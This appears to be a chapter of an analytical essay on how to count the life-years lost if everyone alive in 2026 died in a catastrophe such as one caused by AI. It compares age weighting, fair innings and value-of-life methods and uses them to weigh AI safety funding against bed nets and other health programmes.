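Suppose the multiplier is 0.4 at birth and rises in a straight line to 1 at age 12. According to the chapter on newborn deaths, it is natural for the multiplier to reach 1 by puberty at the latest. Starting at 0.4 makes a 20-year-old's death count about twice as much as a newborn's, which matches the collective judgement of an American expert committee on vaccine priorities in 1985.

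| Age at death | Plain years left | Multiplier | Years after reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birth | 73.8 | 0.40 | 29.5 |
| 2 | 74.0 | 0.50 | 37.0 |
| 5 | 71.4 | 0.65 | 46.4 |
| 12 | 64.8 | 1.00 | 64.8 |
| 20 | 57.3 | 1.00 | 57.3 |

For everyone alive in 2026, this removes 34 billion of the 372 billion life-years and lowers the average from 44.8 to 40.8 years per person. Two-thirds of the reduction comes from children under 5. The total falls by only 9 percent because nothing changes for people over 12, who are four-fifths of the population.

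Preliminary studies by one of the chapter's authors had put the ratio between the two deaths at three or four rather than two. Starting the multiplier at 0.2 gives a ratio of nearly four and a world average of 39.4 years. According to the chapter, nobody has a defensible estimate of the ratio, or even a defensible range. For extinction, this uncertainty changes the average by only a year or two.

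Age weighting matters far more when a donor compares AI work with programmes for children. The table uses the earlier example, in which bed nets for one-year-olds, hospital care for 80-year-olds and AI work each prevent the same number of deaths.

| Method | Value of bed nets relative to AI work | Value of AI work relative to hospital care |
|---|---|---|
| Plain years | 1.67 | 5.3 |
| Age weights | 1.79 | 11.4 |
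| 3% discount | 1.29 | 3.1 |
| Age weights and 3% discount | 1.33 | 7.0 |
| Reduction for early deaths | 0.82 | 4.8 |

Counting the deaths of very young children as a smaller loss is the only method in the table that ranks AI work above bed nets. If the multiplier starts at 0.2, the bed nets are worth about half as much as the AI work. A donor's view about these deaths can therefore reverse the ranking, even though it hardly affects the estimate of the loss from extinction.

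The multiplier could start before birth. Jamison (2026), in *Acting on the Voicelessness Challenge to Democratic Deliberation*, reports that many developmental psychologists and neuroscientists see no sudden change at birth in the capacity for future welfare. Parents' grief and the public's views don't seem to change sharply at birth either. At any time, about 33 million fetuses are within 13 weeks of birth. If the multiplier rises steadily from 0 to 0.4 over those weeks, including these fetuses adds about 0.5 billion life-years to the total, or 0.1 percent.

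### Adults' ties to their own future

A schedule that affects children only leaves out part of McMahan's account. Adults also have weaker ties to their distant future than to next year, because memories fade and plans change. Jamison cites research with Wegener that found people think of their distant future selves much as they think of other people.

If everyone's ties to their future selves weakened by 2 percent for each year ahead, the average loss would fall to 28.0 years and the total to about 233 billion. The rate is only an illustration, since McMahan's formula does not include one. The result is more than a third below the unweighted total, so weakening ties among adults could lower the total for extinction much more than any plausible reduction for infants.

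The arithmetic is the same as for a 2 percent discount, but the justification is different. Economists who discount future health usually apply one rate to everyone. On the time-relative interest account, the rate depends on how strongly a person is connected to their later life, so a 40-year-old with settled plans might have a lower rate than a four-year-old.

### Does a weak connection make death less bad?

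The main objection to the account is that an infant's lack of plans is temporary. If the infant survives, it will become an adult who cares about life as much as anyone. It seems unfair to count its death for less just because it has not yet had time to form ties to its future. We don't think a sleeping person loses less by dying just because they have no conscious wishes at that moment.

Defenders can reply that a sleeping adult still has memories and plans, whereas a newborn has never had any. If an infant dies, the adult it would have become never exists, so nobody with a strong interest in those years loses them. But if someone injures an infant who survives, an adult will later live with the injury, and the account can count that adult's interests in full.

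This reply should appeal to donors who count only people alive today, because they already leave out people who will never exist. But they can still reject it, because the infant exists now and, on the deprivation view, loses its adult years whether or not it can yet imagine them. A donor who judges a death by how much good life the person misses should use the plain count for infants too.

Under this account, people with severe dementia may also have very weak ties to their own future, so their deaths would count for less than the deaths of other people with the same number of years left. A schedule can avoid this by using age alone, as *The badness of death and priorities in health* does when it applies the account to whole populations. This protects disabled adults, but it abandons the account's reason for the reduction, which was the weakness of a person's ties to their future.

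## The fair innings argument

On the time-relative interest account, a death counts for less when the person has weak ties to their own future. Supporters of the fair innings argument instead consider how much life the person has already had. The name comes from cricket, where an innings is a player's turn to bat.

The philosopher John Harris set out the argument in 1985. It starts from the claim that each of us can reasonably expect a normal span of life, often put at 70 years. On this view, dying before that age is unfair, while dying after it is sad but not unfair. Wagland, in *A Fair Innings or a Complete Life*, quotes Harris's view that death in old age is a misfortune, while an early death is both a misfortune and a tragedy. The conclusion is that if we can save only one of two people, we should save the one who has not yet had the normal span.

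Harris meant the fair innings argument as a last resort. Tsuchiya (2000), in *QALYs and ageism*, explains that Harris valued all lives equally, however many years remained, and would normally toss a coin between two patients who both wanted to live. He would choose by age only if doctors could not save both and only one had reached a normal lifespan.

### A cut-off or a sliding weight

Suppose a doctor can save either a 30-year-old who would live two more years or a 75-year-old who would live ten. A doctor who wants to save as many life-years as possible would choose the older patient. Harris's rule favours the younger one, because he thought the number of years gained was irrelevant.

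In 1997 the health economist Alan Williams replaced the cut-off with a sliding weight. He gave extra weight to health gains for people who would otherwise fall short of a fair innings, and less weight to gains for people who would exceed it. Under his approach, the doctor should save the 30-year-old only if each year for that patient counts more than five times as much as a year for the 75-year-old.

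Williams wanted the public to set the weights. In *How economics could extend the scope of ethical discourse* (2001), he imagines two groups of equal size, with life expectancies of 78 and 73 years. A health agency can give everyone two more years or give only the worse-off group four more years. Both plans add the same total number of years, so anyone who prefers the second cares about the gap between the groups.

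Williams then reduces the gain in the second plan to three years, and later to two. Someone who finds the plans equally good at three years values one year for the worse-off group as much as two years for the better-off group. Someone who still prefers the second plan at two years would deny the better-off group a gain even though the worse-off group gets nothing extra.

### A formula that favours shorter lives

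Adler, Ferranna and colleagues (2021), in *Fair innings?*, derive a sliding weight from economic theory. A utilitarian adds up everyone's well-being over their whole lives. A prioritarian, who gives extra weight to people who are worse off, adjusts each person's well-being before adding:

social welfare = Σ*g*(*u*ᵢ)

Here *u*ᵢ is the lifetime well-being of person *i*, and *g* is a function that rises ever more slowly as well-being increases. An extra year therefore counts for more in a short life than in a long one.

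As a simple example, we can measure well-being by years lived and use the square root for *g*. The value of saving someone aged *a* with *e* years left is then √(*a* + *e*) − √*a*. On the world life table, this is 3.35 for a 30-year-old and 0.46 for an 80-year-old. The younger person's death counts about 7.2 times as much as the older person's, compared with 5.6 times if we only count the years left.

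*Explaining rule of rescue obligations in healthcare allocation* introduces fair innings principles with the intuition that we have reason to give 5 more years to a 40-year-old rather than 6 to a 70-year-old. The square-root formula also fits this intuition, since the younger patient's gain is worth 0.38 and the older patient's 0.35.

Adler and colleagues use a more detailed model, in which people have different lifetime incomes and risks of death. When they applied it to American survival and income data, a moderately curved function gave priority to the young but did not distinguish by income. They think this matches most people's views on life-saving policies.

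### Who decides what is normal?

In *Why the fair innings argument is not persuasive*, Rivlin (2000) concludes that the arguments for the view fail and that nobody should use it to ration health care by age. The weakest premise is that there is a normal lifespan. With a cut-off at 70, a 69-year-old takes priority over a 71-year-old, although they have lived almost equally long.

Harris saw a similar problem with always saving the younger patient, because he thought it invidious to prefer one person to another over a small difference in age. A referee of Tsuchiya's article pointed out that Harris's own cut-off has the same problem for people just above and below it.

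A sliding weight avoids this, since a two-year difference in age changes the weight only slightly. Bognar (2015), in *Fair Innings*, considers justifications based on good consequences, fairness and what people would agree to, and finds that all of them have implausible implications. Davies (2016), in *Fair Innings and Time-Relative Claims*, describes Bognar's prioritarian alternative, in which a person's claim to more years weakens slightly with each year they live, but a large enough benefit to an older patient can still outweigh a small one to a younger patient.

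Rising life expectancy creates another difficulty. If medicine can slow ageing, human biology may set no fixed limit to life, and the normal span will keep getting longer. An age that counted as a fair innings in 2000 might fall short of one in 2026.

Williams could accept a moving standard because he defined a fair innings by people's actual lifespans and by how much inequality in lifespan they are willing to accept. Fairness is a comparison with other people, so the standard can reasonably rise when everyone lives longer. Tsuchiya similarly expects that a society where half the people died before 50 would set the threshold at around 50 or lower.

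But a standard that follows local death rates gives strange results across countries. If each country's life expectancy at birth defined its normal span, a Nigerian who died at 60 would have had a fair innings, but a Japanese person who died at 80 would not. A single global threshold avoids this, as does a formula like the square root, which compares lifespans directly without a threshold.

### Equal lifespans, hard lives and bad habits

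If unequal lifespans are unfair in themselves, we could make the world fairer by ending the lives of people who have passed the normal span. Oliver Leaman pointed out this extreme form of egalitarianism, and Wagland suggests that it might support compulsory euthanasia. Wagland thinks the argument is more plausible as a rule for sharing medical resources than as a demand for equal lifespans. The prioritarian formula also avoids the problem, because every extra year adds something to the total, so killing an old person can only reduce it.

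Age can also be a poor guide to how much someone has had from life. Wagland describes the objection that an old woman who has lived in hardship may have enjoyed less than a comfortable young man. Williams can partly answer this objection by counting QALYs, and the prioritarian formula can also include poverty and loneliness if we have the data. Life tables don't contain those data, so worldwide estimates have to rely on age.

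Wagland also objects that the argument ignores personal responsibility. It would give a middle-aged heavy smoker priority over an old person who has always looked after their health. Supporters could use age only to choose between equally responsible people, but Wagland answers that the older person has been responsible for longer. This objection matters more for hospital treatment than for extinction, where a healthy lifestyle would not affect who died.

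Some philosophers think we should consider how people fare at particular times as well as over their whole lives. Dennis McKerlie argues that a society is unjust if one group does well while another suffers, even if the groups later change places. This view often favours old people, who are more likely to be ill or poor. Davies points out that it makes little difference if one of two patients will die, because either would be equally badly off without treatment, so the total length of their lives decides who should be treated. In an extinction, everyone would likewise be equally badly off.

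### Public opinion and medical guidelines

Evidence of public support is mixed. *Value judgment of health interventions from different perspectives* reports that, in studies using hypothetical scenarios, people's preferences fitted fair innings better than rules based on the severity of illness. Davies, following Bognar, notes that people who know only the patients' ages may assume that the older patient has also had more happiness and opportunity, so their answers may reflect concern for more than years lived.

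*Should age matter in COVID-19 triage?* found much less support for the idea among participants in a deliberative study, who strongly rejected it from the start as arbitrary and unfair. *Systemising triage* found the idea in only a few COVID-19 guidelines, including those for intensive care in Australia and New Zealand, which allowed doctors to prefer younger patients when clinical priority was similar. Belgian and Spanish guidelines explicitly rejected it.

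### Fair innings when everyone dies

A catastrophe in 2026 that killed everyone would kill 584 million people aged 70 or over, 7 percent of the world's population. More than half of the victims would be under 35 and would have had less than half of a 70-year innings.

The fair innings argument cannot justify ranking these victims by age. Harris would choose by age only when we cannot save both people, and preventing the catastrophe saves both the 80-year-old and the child. When counting the catastrophe's victims, a supporter of fair innings can therefore accept the full loss of 372 billion life-years.

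Age becomes relevant again when a donor has to choose between AI work and another cause. That choice is more like setting a public health budget than choosing between two patients. According to *Healthcare Priorities*, people propose favouring the young less often when setting budgets than when choosing between patients, so a donor might accept the fair innings argument for patients and still reject it for causes.

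A donor who does apply it with a cut-off at 70 could count only the years that people would have lived before that age:

years expected before 70 = *e*ₓ − *s*ₓ × *e*₇₀

Here *s*ₓ is the chance that someone aged *x* will reach 70, and *e*₇₀ is the 14.5 years they would then have left. Someone aged 32.5, for example, has 45.75 years left and a 76 percent chance of reaching 70, so 34.7 of those years come before 70.

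Repeating this for every age band gives about 280 billion life-years, or 33.7 per person, which is a quarter less than the unweighted total. The earlier figure of 301 billion was higher because it assumed that everyone under 70 would live to that age. About 6 billion of the 92 billion excluded years belong to people already 70 or older, and the rest are years that younger people would have lived after 70. A cut-off at 80 would raise the total to about 333 billion.

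Harris would not have counted years this way. Tsuchiya notes that he thought a fair innings had value only when complete, so someone who dies at 40 has not had a fairer innings than someone who dies at 30. On that view, we should count the people who lose their chance of reaching 70. At current death rates, about 6.0 billion of the 7.7 billion people now under 70 would otherwise reach that age.

The table compares AI work with three programmes that each prevent the same number of deaths. A value above 1 means the programme does more good than the AI work. The values are original calculations from the world period life table. The last row is calculated as if each person will live exactly as long as the life table predicts.

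| Method | Bed nets at age 1 | Treatment at age 60 | Hospital care at age 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All remaining years | 1.67 | 0.48 | 0.19 |
| Years before 70 only | 1.90 | 0.28 | 0 |
| Chance of reaching 70 | 1.01 | 1.18 | 0 |
| Square root of lifespan | 2.26 | 0.38 | 0.14 |

Counting the chance of reaching 70 removes almost all of the bed nets' advantage, because a one-year-old has a 73 percent chance of reaching that age, compared with 72 percent for the average person alive today. It also makes 69-year-olds the best people to save, since about 98 percent of them will reach 70. Few supporters of fair innings would welcome that result, because their aim was to help people who would otherwise die young.

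Counting only the years before 70 avoids this, but it gives no value to saving an 80-year-old. The square root gives such a person some weight and increases the advantage of the bed nets over AI work, but it still favors shorter lives only mildly. In Williams's two-group example, it makes a year for the worse-off group count only 3 percent more than a year for the better-off group.

As with the DALY age weights, the choice of scale for the square root affects the world total but not the comparisons in the table. If we give a weight of 1 to a year added to a life that would otherwise end at 70, the loss is about 473 billion weighted years.

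### Four ways to decide who is worse off

Bostrom considers lifespan as part of a different question, how soon people alive today should want superintelligence if it might either kill them or greatly extend their lives. Old people have less time to wait, so giving them extra weight favours an earlier launch. Extra weight for the young favours a later one. Bostrom describes four ways in which lifespan might make someone worse off:

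| What makes a person worse off | Who gets extra weight | Effect on the best launch date |
|---|---|---|
| Having few years left | Old people | Earlier |
| Having lived few years so far | Young people | Later |
| Having a short total lifespan | Mostly older people in rich countries, unclear in poor ones | Earlier in rich countries |
| Dying before about 70 | Young people | Later |

The third row depends on progress in medicine. On the world period table, a 10-year-old can expect to live to 76.8 and a 60-year-old to 81.7, so the child has the shorter expected lifespan. If death rates fall by 1 percent a year, the figures become 83.9 and 83.2, and the order reverses. Bostrom's result for rich countries likewise assumes that life expectancy keeps rising at recent rates.

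Bostrom also thinks that people in poor countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich ones, even after allowing for their younger populations. The earlier regional estimates suggest the opposite, with about 46 years left in Africa and 39 in Europe. Adding the average ages, 24 in Africa and 44 in Europe, gives total lifespans of about 70 and 83. Africans are therefore worse off by total lifespan, even though they have more years left.

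### The 10-year-old and the 20-year-old

Bostrom rejects the idea that having lived fewer years gives someone a stronger claim. In his example, a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old have a genetic disease that will kill each of them at 30. The only available dose of a treatment would let one of them live to 50. On the view he rejects, the 10-year-old has the stronger claim. Bostrom finds this implausible and thinks their claims are equal, or perhaps that the 20-year-old's is stronger.

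The example is convincing, but it doesn't refute every form of the fair innings argument. *Explaining rule of rescue obligations in healthcare allocation* argues that a patient's claim to treatment depends on their expected age at death, not their current age. Both patients will die at 30 without treatment, so on this view they have equal claims. Williams's weights give the same answer because they depend on expected lifetime health. The square-root formula does too, since treatment raises either patient's lifespan from 30 to 50.

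Bostrom's case counts against Bognar's proposal if we take the proposal literally, since Davies describes it as weakening a person's claim with each year already lived. But Bognar is mainly concerned with patients who need treatment to survive. As Davies notes, those who go untreated will die soon, so the years they have already lived nearly equal their total lifespan. Bognar could use total lifespan instead and reach almost the same conclusions.

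An extinction in 2026 is a case of this kind. A 10-year-old would die at 10 and a 20-year-old at 20, so Bostrom's example is no reason to change the comparisons with other programmes.

For a later catastrophe, we should use people's ages when it happens. Someone who is 10 in 2026 would be 40 in 2056. With the square-root formula and a weight of 1 at age 70, the first year lost has a weight of 2.6 if the person dies at 10 and 1.3 if they die at 40. Using their age in 2026 would make that year count twice as much as it should.

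### Is a life full at seventy?

The last of Bostrom's four views, which he calls the "full cup", is that life fills up at about 70 and further years add little. He distinguishes this from fair innings, which depends on comparison with other people. If humans normally lived to 500, someone who died at 100 would have missed a fair innings, but their cup would have been full for 30 years.

The two views also differ on how to measure the loss from extinction. On the full cup view, losing the years after 70 does little harm to the victims themselves, so the loss is close to 280 billion life-years even when we aren't comparing it with anything else. A supporter of fair innings can say that those years matter as much as earlier ones to the people who lose them, and still give the later years less weight when someone younger needs the same help.

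Bostrom accepts that the full cup view would favour a significantly later launch of superintelligence, because the young would have more to lose from a catastrophe and very long lives would be a smaller benefit if all went well. But he thinks the view confuses old age with the pain, loneliness and declining health that often come with it. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. Those still alive a year later were even less willing to give up time.

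A defender could reply that people's desire to stay alive does not prove that their later years are as good as their earlier ones. But if those years are worse because of ill health, the total of about 296 billion QALYs already accounts for that. A donor who then excluded every year after 70 from that total because old people are often ill would be counting the same ill health twice.

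## Comparison with published estimates for people alive today

Published estimates of extinction risk for people alive today count each death as 32.5 life-years, 40 life-years, one life or several million dollars. Few start from population counts by age and a life table. Calculating the loss that way raises it by 10 to 40 percent in most of the estimates. It also reduces the advantage of AI work over programmes for children by about 40 percent.

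### Lewis's 32.5 years

Lewis used a world average age of 38 in 2018 and a life expectancy of 70.5, which left 32.5 years per person, or 247 billion life-years for 7.6 billion people. With that total, spending $1 billion to reduce one year's extinction risk would save life-years at between $1,500 and $26,000 each, with a mean of $9,200.

Lewis uses an average age of 38, well above demographers' figures. Carey and Rao give an average age of 32.7 for 2020, a life expectancy at birth of 72.0, and an average of 44.2 years left. Lewis's estimate of the average years left is 11.7 lower. Lewis's higher average age accounts for 5.3 years of that gap and the lower life expectancy for 1.5. The other 4.9 come from subtracting average age from life expectancy at birth.

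With 44.2 years per person, the total for 2018 rises to 336 billion life-years and the mean cost falls to about $6,800 per life-year. Deducting a fifth of those years for ill health brings the cost back up to about $8,500 per QALY, close to Lewis's original figure.

The way Lewis averaged the costs matters more than either correction. Lewis expected the $1 billion to save about 330,000 life-years, at $3,000 each, which is a third of $9,200. The difference is probably because Lewis's model covers a range of outcomes, and those where the money achieves little greatly raise the mean cost per life-year. For example, if the project were equally likely to save 600,000 life-years or 60,000, the cost per life-year would be about $1,700 or $16,700, with a mean of $9,200. But the project would save 330,000 life-years on average, at $3,000 each.

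A donor who wants to save as many life-years as possible on average should use the lower figure, which falls to about $2,200 if each person has 44.2 years of life remaining.

### Bostrom's 40 years

Bostrom subtracts a median age of a little over 30 from a life expectancy of 73 and rounds the result to 40 years. For 8.3 billion people, that makes 332 billion life-years, compared with 372 billion in the full calculation.

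Bostrom uses the 40 years to ask when launching superintelligence would raise life expectancy. The launch kills everyone immediately with probability *x*. Otherwise, medicine keeps everyone's risk of dying as low as that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives them about 1,400 more years. Life expectancy rises if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below 97.1 percent. Replacing 40 with 44.8 lowers the threshold to 96.8 percent. The change is small because each extra year of current remaining life expectancy lowers the threshold by only 1/1,400, or about 0.07 percentage points.

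The correction matters more if superintelligence adds fewer years to people's lives. Bostrom also considers a rise in remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 60, which gives a threshold of 33 percent. If people start with 44.8 years and gain the same 20, the threshold falls to 31 percent. If remaining life expectancy after the launch is still 60 years, it falls to 25 percent.

The threshold shows only where average life expectancy starts to rise, and a risk below it may still be unacceptable. A launch that was certain to kill 96 percent of people would raise the average if the other 4 percent gained 1,400 years each.

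Age structure has a larger effect on how long to delay a launch. To answer that question, Bostrom assumes that everyone has the same yearly chance of dying before superintelligence arrives. An average of 40 remaining years requires a yearly chance of 2.5 percent, which would mean more than 200 million deaths in the first year. Yet Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to only 62 million a year.

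The real death rate is lower because most people alive are young and will die decades from now. If everyone had a constant 2.5 percent chance of dying each year, 22 percent would die within ten years, compared with 8 percent in the age-band calculation. A model that assumes the constant rate makes a ten-year delay look nearly three times as deadly as it would be, and so favours launching too early.

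### The cost of saving a life

In one informal comparison, saving a life costs $375 through work on AI risk and $4,500, or 12 times as much, through bed nets. The AI figure comes from assuming that spending $100 million a year for 30 years would reduce the risk from 10 percent to 9.9 percent. With 8 billion people alive, that would save 8 million lives in expectation for $3 billion.

The bed net figure is still in line with GiveWell's estimates. On a page updated in April 2025, GiveWell (2017) says its top charities can save a life for roughly $3,500 to $5,500, based on 2021 figures. GiveWell's *How Much Does It Cost To Save a Life?* (2023) includes a 2024 estimate of about $3,000 to save a life with preventive malaria medicine in Nigeria. Each monthly treatment costs $1.37 and a child receives 4.4 of them on average, so $3,000 protects about 500 children for a season.

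GiveWell's *Metrics Report 2025* gives a rough check on these numbers. GiveWell directed $427 million to programmes that year and expected them to save about 86,000 lives, or about one for every $5,000. The true cost per life was probably lower, because the 86,000 covers only lives saved by grants mainly intended to prevent deaths, while the $427 million also paid for other work.

The world life table gives a two-year-old 74.0 more years of life, so at $4,500 per life saved, bed nets cost about $61 per life-year. AI work costs about $8.40 per life-year, based on the average person's 44.8 remaining years. Counting life-years instead of lives reduces AI work's cost advantage from twelvefold to 7.3-fold. For a newborn in Nigeria, using national life tables for both options, the advantage would be about 9.5-fold.

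Bed nets could look slightly worse if they save some of the same children repeatedly. In *Are our Top Charities saving the same lives each year?*, GiveWell guesses that it overestimates total lives saved by about 10 percent for this reason. Children who survive may also have fewer years left to live than GiveWell assumes.

The timing of the AI risk, which is left out of the $375 figure, matters more. If the risk is spread evenly over a century, people alive today lose on average only 29 percent as many life-years as they would if the catastrophe happened now, and AI work costs about $29 per life-year, roughly half as much as bed nets. If all the risk falls in the next ten years, bed nets still cost about 6.5 times as much per life-year as AI work.

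The comparison also depends on how much good the next dollar would do. If the best AI projects already have enough money and the next dollar is only a tenth as effective, AI work costs $84 per life-year even with no allowance for timing, which is more than bed nets cost.

Lewis's starting assumptions imply a cost of about $130,000 per life, roughly 350 times the informal estimate. Nearly all of the gap comes from two uncertain assumptions, about risk and spending, and neither depends on how many years people have left. The informal estimate uses a risk over the century that is ten times as high, and it puts the cost of cutting that risk by one-hundredth at $3 billion, compared with $100 billion for Lewis's project.

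Most people now die old, so an ordinary death takes fewer years of life, on average, than a death in an extinction would. Applying the world life table to the 2026 population gives about 64 million deaths a year, with an average of 21 years lost per death. Multiplying those 21 years by 8.3 billion people would give less than half of the life-years lost in an extinction.

### GiveWell's values by age

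GiveWell (2025) does not value every remaining year equally. Its unit is the value of doubling one person's consumption for a year. Preventing a death is worth 84 units for a newborn, 127 at ages 1 to 4, and 134 at ages 5 to 9. The value then falls to 86 at age 40 and 12 above age 80.

GiveWell based the shape of this curve on a survey of about 70 large donors (60 percent of the weight), years of life lost (30 percent), and one staff member's values (10 percent). GiveWell calls the approach incomplete and says it is not satisfied with it.

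With linear interpolation between those ages, the average value for everyone alive in 2026 is about 91. A death at age 2 therefore counts 1.4 times as much as an average death in an extinction, compared with 1.65 times when counting remaining years. Using the 1.4 ratio reduces the twelvefold gap in cost per life to 8.6-fold. A newborn's death counts slightly less than the average.

In early 2019, GiveWell valued a child's death at 48 and an adult's at 85, based mainly on its staff's judgements. With those values, AI work would have been about 20 times as cost-effective as bed nets. GiveWell then paid for a survey of about 2,000 people living in poverty in Ghana and Kenya, who valued young children's lives much more highly than adults'. It combined the results with its earlier work and raised both values to 100, which would leave AI work 12 times as cost-effective as bed nets.

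Counting benefits other than survival reduces the gap again. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) estimates in *Allocating $175M to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2026* (2025) that 77 percent of the benefits of GiveWell's grants come through health and the rest through income. If bed nets have the same split, adding their income benefits lowers the gap from 8.6-fold to about 6.6-fold. Coefficient Giving gives health 25 percent more weight relative to income than GiveWell does, which would make the gap 6.9-fold.

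Coefficient Giving plans to fund global health work that does at least about 2,000 times as much good as it costs, measured in the funder's own units. If one DALY were worth $100,000 in those units, Coefficient Giving would pay up to $50 per DALY. AI work would qualify at $8.40 or $29 per life-year, but not at $84.

Judgements about speculative projects can matter more than the choice of age values. When GiveWell and Coefficient Giving assessed a sample of Coefficient Giving's grants in 2025, their cost-effectiveness estimates differed roughly threefold. GiveWell is more sceptical about policy and research grants that might achieve a great deal or nothing, and most AI safety work is of this kind.

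### Turning the value of a life into a value per year

Governments often put a monetary value on preventing deaths, using the value of a statistical life (VSL). Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $1,180 to lower their risk of dying this year by 1 in 10,000. Together they would pay $11.8 million to prevent one expected death, so their VSL is $11.8 million, which is the US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021. Shulman and Thornley explain in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that researchers either ask people what they would pay or observe their choices, such as how much extra pay they require for a dangerous job.

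Dividing the value of a statistical life (VSL) by remaining years of life gives a value per life-year. With a VSL of $10 million and 40 years left, each year is worth $250,000. At that rate, the average death in an extinction, which loses 44.8 life-years, is valued at $11.2 million.

This method assumes that a year of life is worth the same at every age. A one-year-old's death then counts for $18.7 million and an 80-year-old's for $2.1 million. If a government instead values every death at $10 million, the average death in an extinction also counts for $10 million, whatever the world's age structure.

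The division also assumes that people value distant years as much as the next one. With a 3 percent discount rate, 40 future years count as about 23, so each discounted year is worth about $430,000. Multiplying this by the world average of 23.1 discounted years gives about $10 million per death. Using the undiscounted average of 44.8 years instead would wrongly give $19 million.

A life-year value taken from another source may not match the VSL. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal analysis of the danger from particle accelerators, values a life at $5 million and a year of life at $129,000. These values are consistent only if the average person has about 39 years left. If the average is 44.8 years, the yearly value gives $5.8 million per death.

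### Small risks and large ones

People's choices about small risks reveal their value of a statistical life (VSL), but an AI catastrophe could be a large risk. *The Black Hole Case* argues that the value of a life does not depend on how likely its loss is, and criticises the legal scholar Richard Posner for using different values for different probabilities. If this is right, a 1 in 100 risk of death should count 100 times as much as a 1 in 10,000 risk.

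A person's ability to pay does not increase in the same way. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, calculates that a VSL of $10 million implies that an American would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1 percent risk of death, which is more than annual US output per person (about $85,000). Someone who had already given up half their income would find each further dollar harder to spare.

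It is reasonable to give each life the same value at any probability when measuring the harm of a catastrophe, but a country deciding how much to spend also has to consider what its people would give up, as Jones does.

### Jones's share of GDP

Jones calculates how much Americans should spend each year to reduce the risk of AI killing everyone, if they care only about themselves. In the main case, there is a 1 percent risk of this happening in ten years. Spending could remove at most half of that risk, and spending one full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it.

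Jones takes a typical American to be 40 years old with 40 years left, and values that life at $10 million. Since the catastrophe comes ten years later, when this person has 30 years left, the value falls to $7.5 million. After a small discount for the delay, it equals about 120 years of average consumption. For modest spending, Jones uses the approximation

share of GDP to spend each year ≈ *W* − 1 / (*ξT*)

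where *W* is what people would pay to remove the removable risk, as a multiple of a year's GDP per person, *ξ* is the share of that risk that spending a year's GDP would remove, and *T* is the number of years of spending. In the main case, *W* is 120 × 1% × 0.5 = 0.6. The second term is 1 / (0.5 × 10) = 0.2, so the formula suggests spending 40 percent of GDP. That is too much for the approximation to work, because it ignores the growing hardship of giving up more consumption. The exact solution is 15.8 percent.

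Using Goldstein and Lee's figure of 45.8 remaining years for the average American raises this result slightly. At $250,000 per year, the average life is worth $11.5 million, and solving Jones's equation again gives 17.7 percent of GDP. If we instead keep the value of a life at $10 million and spread it over 45.8 years, the result is only 16.3 percent. This is still an increase because the ten years before the catastrophe are a smaller share of the remaining life.

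Changes in the risk or the effectiveness of spending have larger effects. Halving the risk lowers the best level of spending to 8.3 percent of GDP, and reducing the share of the risk that spending can remove from a half to a fifth lowers it to 5.9 percent. Across 10 million simulations with different assumptions, Jones found an average of 8.1 percent, but in a third of them the best choice was to spend nothing, usually because the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it.

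Jones motivates the model with Covid-19, which posed a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent and led the United States to give up nearly 4 percent of GDP. Counting only deaths understates how much worse extinction would be, because American Covid-19 victims lost an average of only 11.7 years of life. A 0.3 percent risk of losing 11.7 years is an expected loss of about 13 days per person. A 1 percent risk of extinction, with an average loss of 45.8 years, is an expected loss of 167 days, 13 times as much.

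Spending at the same rate per life-year would therefore justify giving up about 52 percent of one year's GDP to avoid the AI risk, or 5 percent a year for a decade. Spending at the same rate per death would justify only about 13 percent in total. Both figures depend on the assumption that the response to Covid-19 was about right, and Jones says there is little sense that it was.

### Shulman and Thornley's cost-benefit test

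Shulman and Thornley use the value of a statistical life (VSL) to test whether the US government should spend up to $400 billion over ten years on preventing nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. At most $10 billion of this would go to AI safety and governance. They assume the programme lowers the risk of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by 0.1 percentage points.

If 5 billion of the world's 9 billion people die, each American has a 5 in 9 chance of being among them. The programme therefore saves about 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million per life, the lowest value in the Department of Transportation's range, these lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley assume that the whole benefit arrives ten years later and discount it by 7 percent a year, which leaves $646 billion, still enough for the programme to pass the test.

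They also calculate the benefit in life-years, using the projected number of Americans at each age and a US life table. Preventing everyone's death in 2033 would save about 14.6 billion American life-years, or 44 for each of the 330 million people in their main calculation. At $100,000 per QALY, the programme is worth $412 billion, only slightly more than it costs.

The $646 billion and $412 billion estimates differ only in the value they assign to a year of life. Spread over 44 years, a VSL of $7 million is worth about $158,000 per year. At $50,000 per QALY, a threshold American researchers often cite, the benefit drops to $206 billion and the programme fails the cost-benefit test. Shulman and Thornley reply that this threshold has no special moral authority and has not kept up with inflation or income growth since the 1990s.

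Leaving out people not yet born can also reverse the result. Shulman and Thornley estimate that about 80 percent of the American life-years saved in 2035 would belong to people alive in 2025, close to the 76 percent the earlier calculation gives for the world in 2036. The benefit to living Americans is $517 billion with the VSL but about $330 billion at $100,000 per QALY. A near-termist who uses the lower value per year would reject the programme.

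But Shulman and Thornley consider 0.1 percentage points a cautious assumption and think 0.5 more likely. That would make the benefit to living Americans about $1.6 trillion at $100,000 per QALY, four times the cost.

### Why an American value does not fit the world

The American value of a statistical life is much too high to represent what most people in the world could pay. At $10 million per person, the lives of 8.3 billion people would be worth $83 quadrillion, hundreds of times what the world produces in a year.

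One solution is to scale the value of a life to income. Jones's $10 million is about 180 times yearly consumption per American ($56,000 in 2023). At the same ratio, the life of someone who consumes $1,000 a year is worth $180,000. This may be a fair estimate of what that person would give up for safety, but it would be a poor measure of how much a catastrophe harms each person, because it counts an American's death 56 times as much.

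The ratio might also change with income. GiveWell notes that VSL studies often find a year of healthy life to be worth two to three times as much as doubling someone's income for a year, but that it has seen little relevant research from poorer countries. Very poor people may need extra money so urgently that they would give up a smaller share of their income for safety.

Jones partly avoids the problem by expressing spending as a share of GDP. If people everywhere valued their lives at 180 times their yearly consumption and faced the same risk, the best share would be about the same in rich and poor countries. Shulman and Thornley avoid it by counting only American lives, which leaves out 96 percent of the life-years lost in an extinction.

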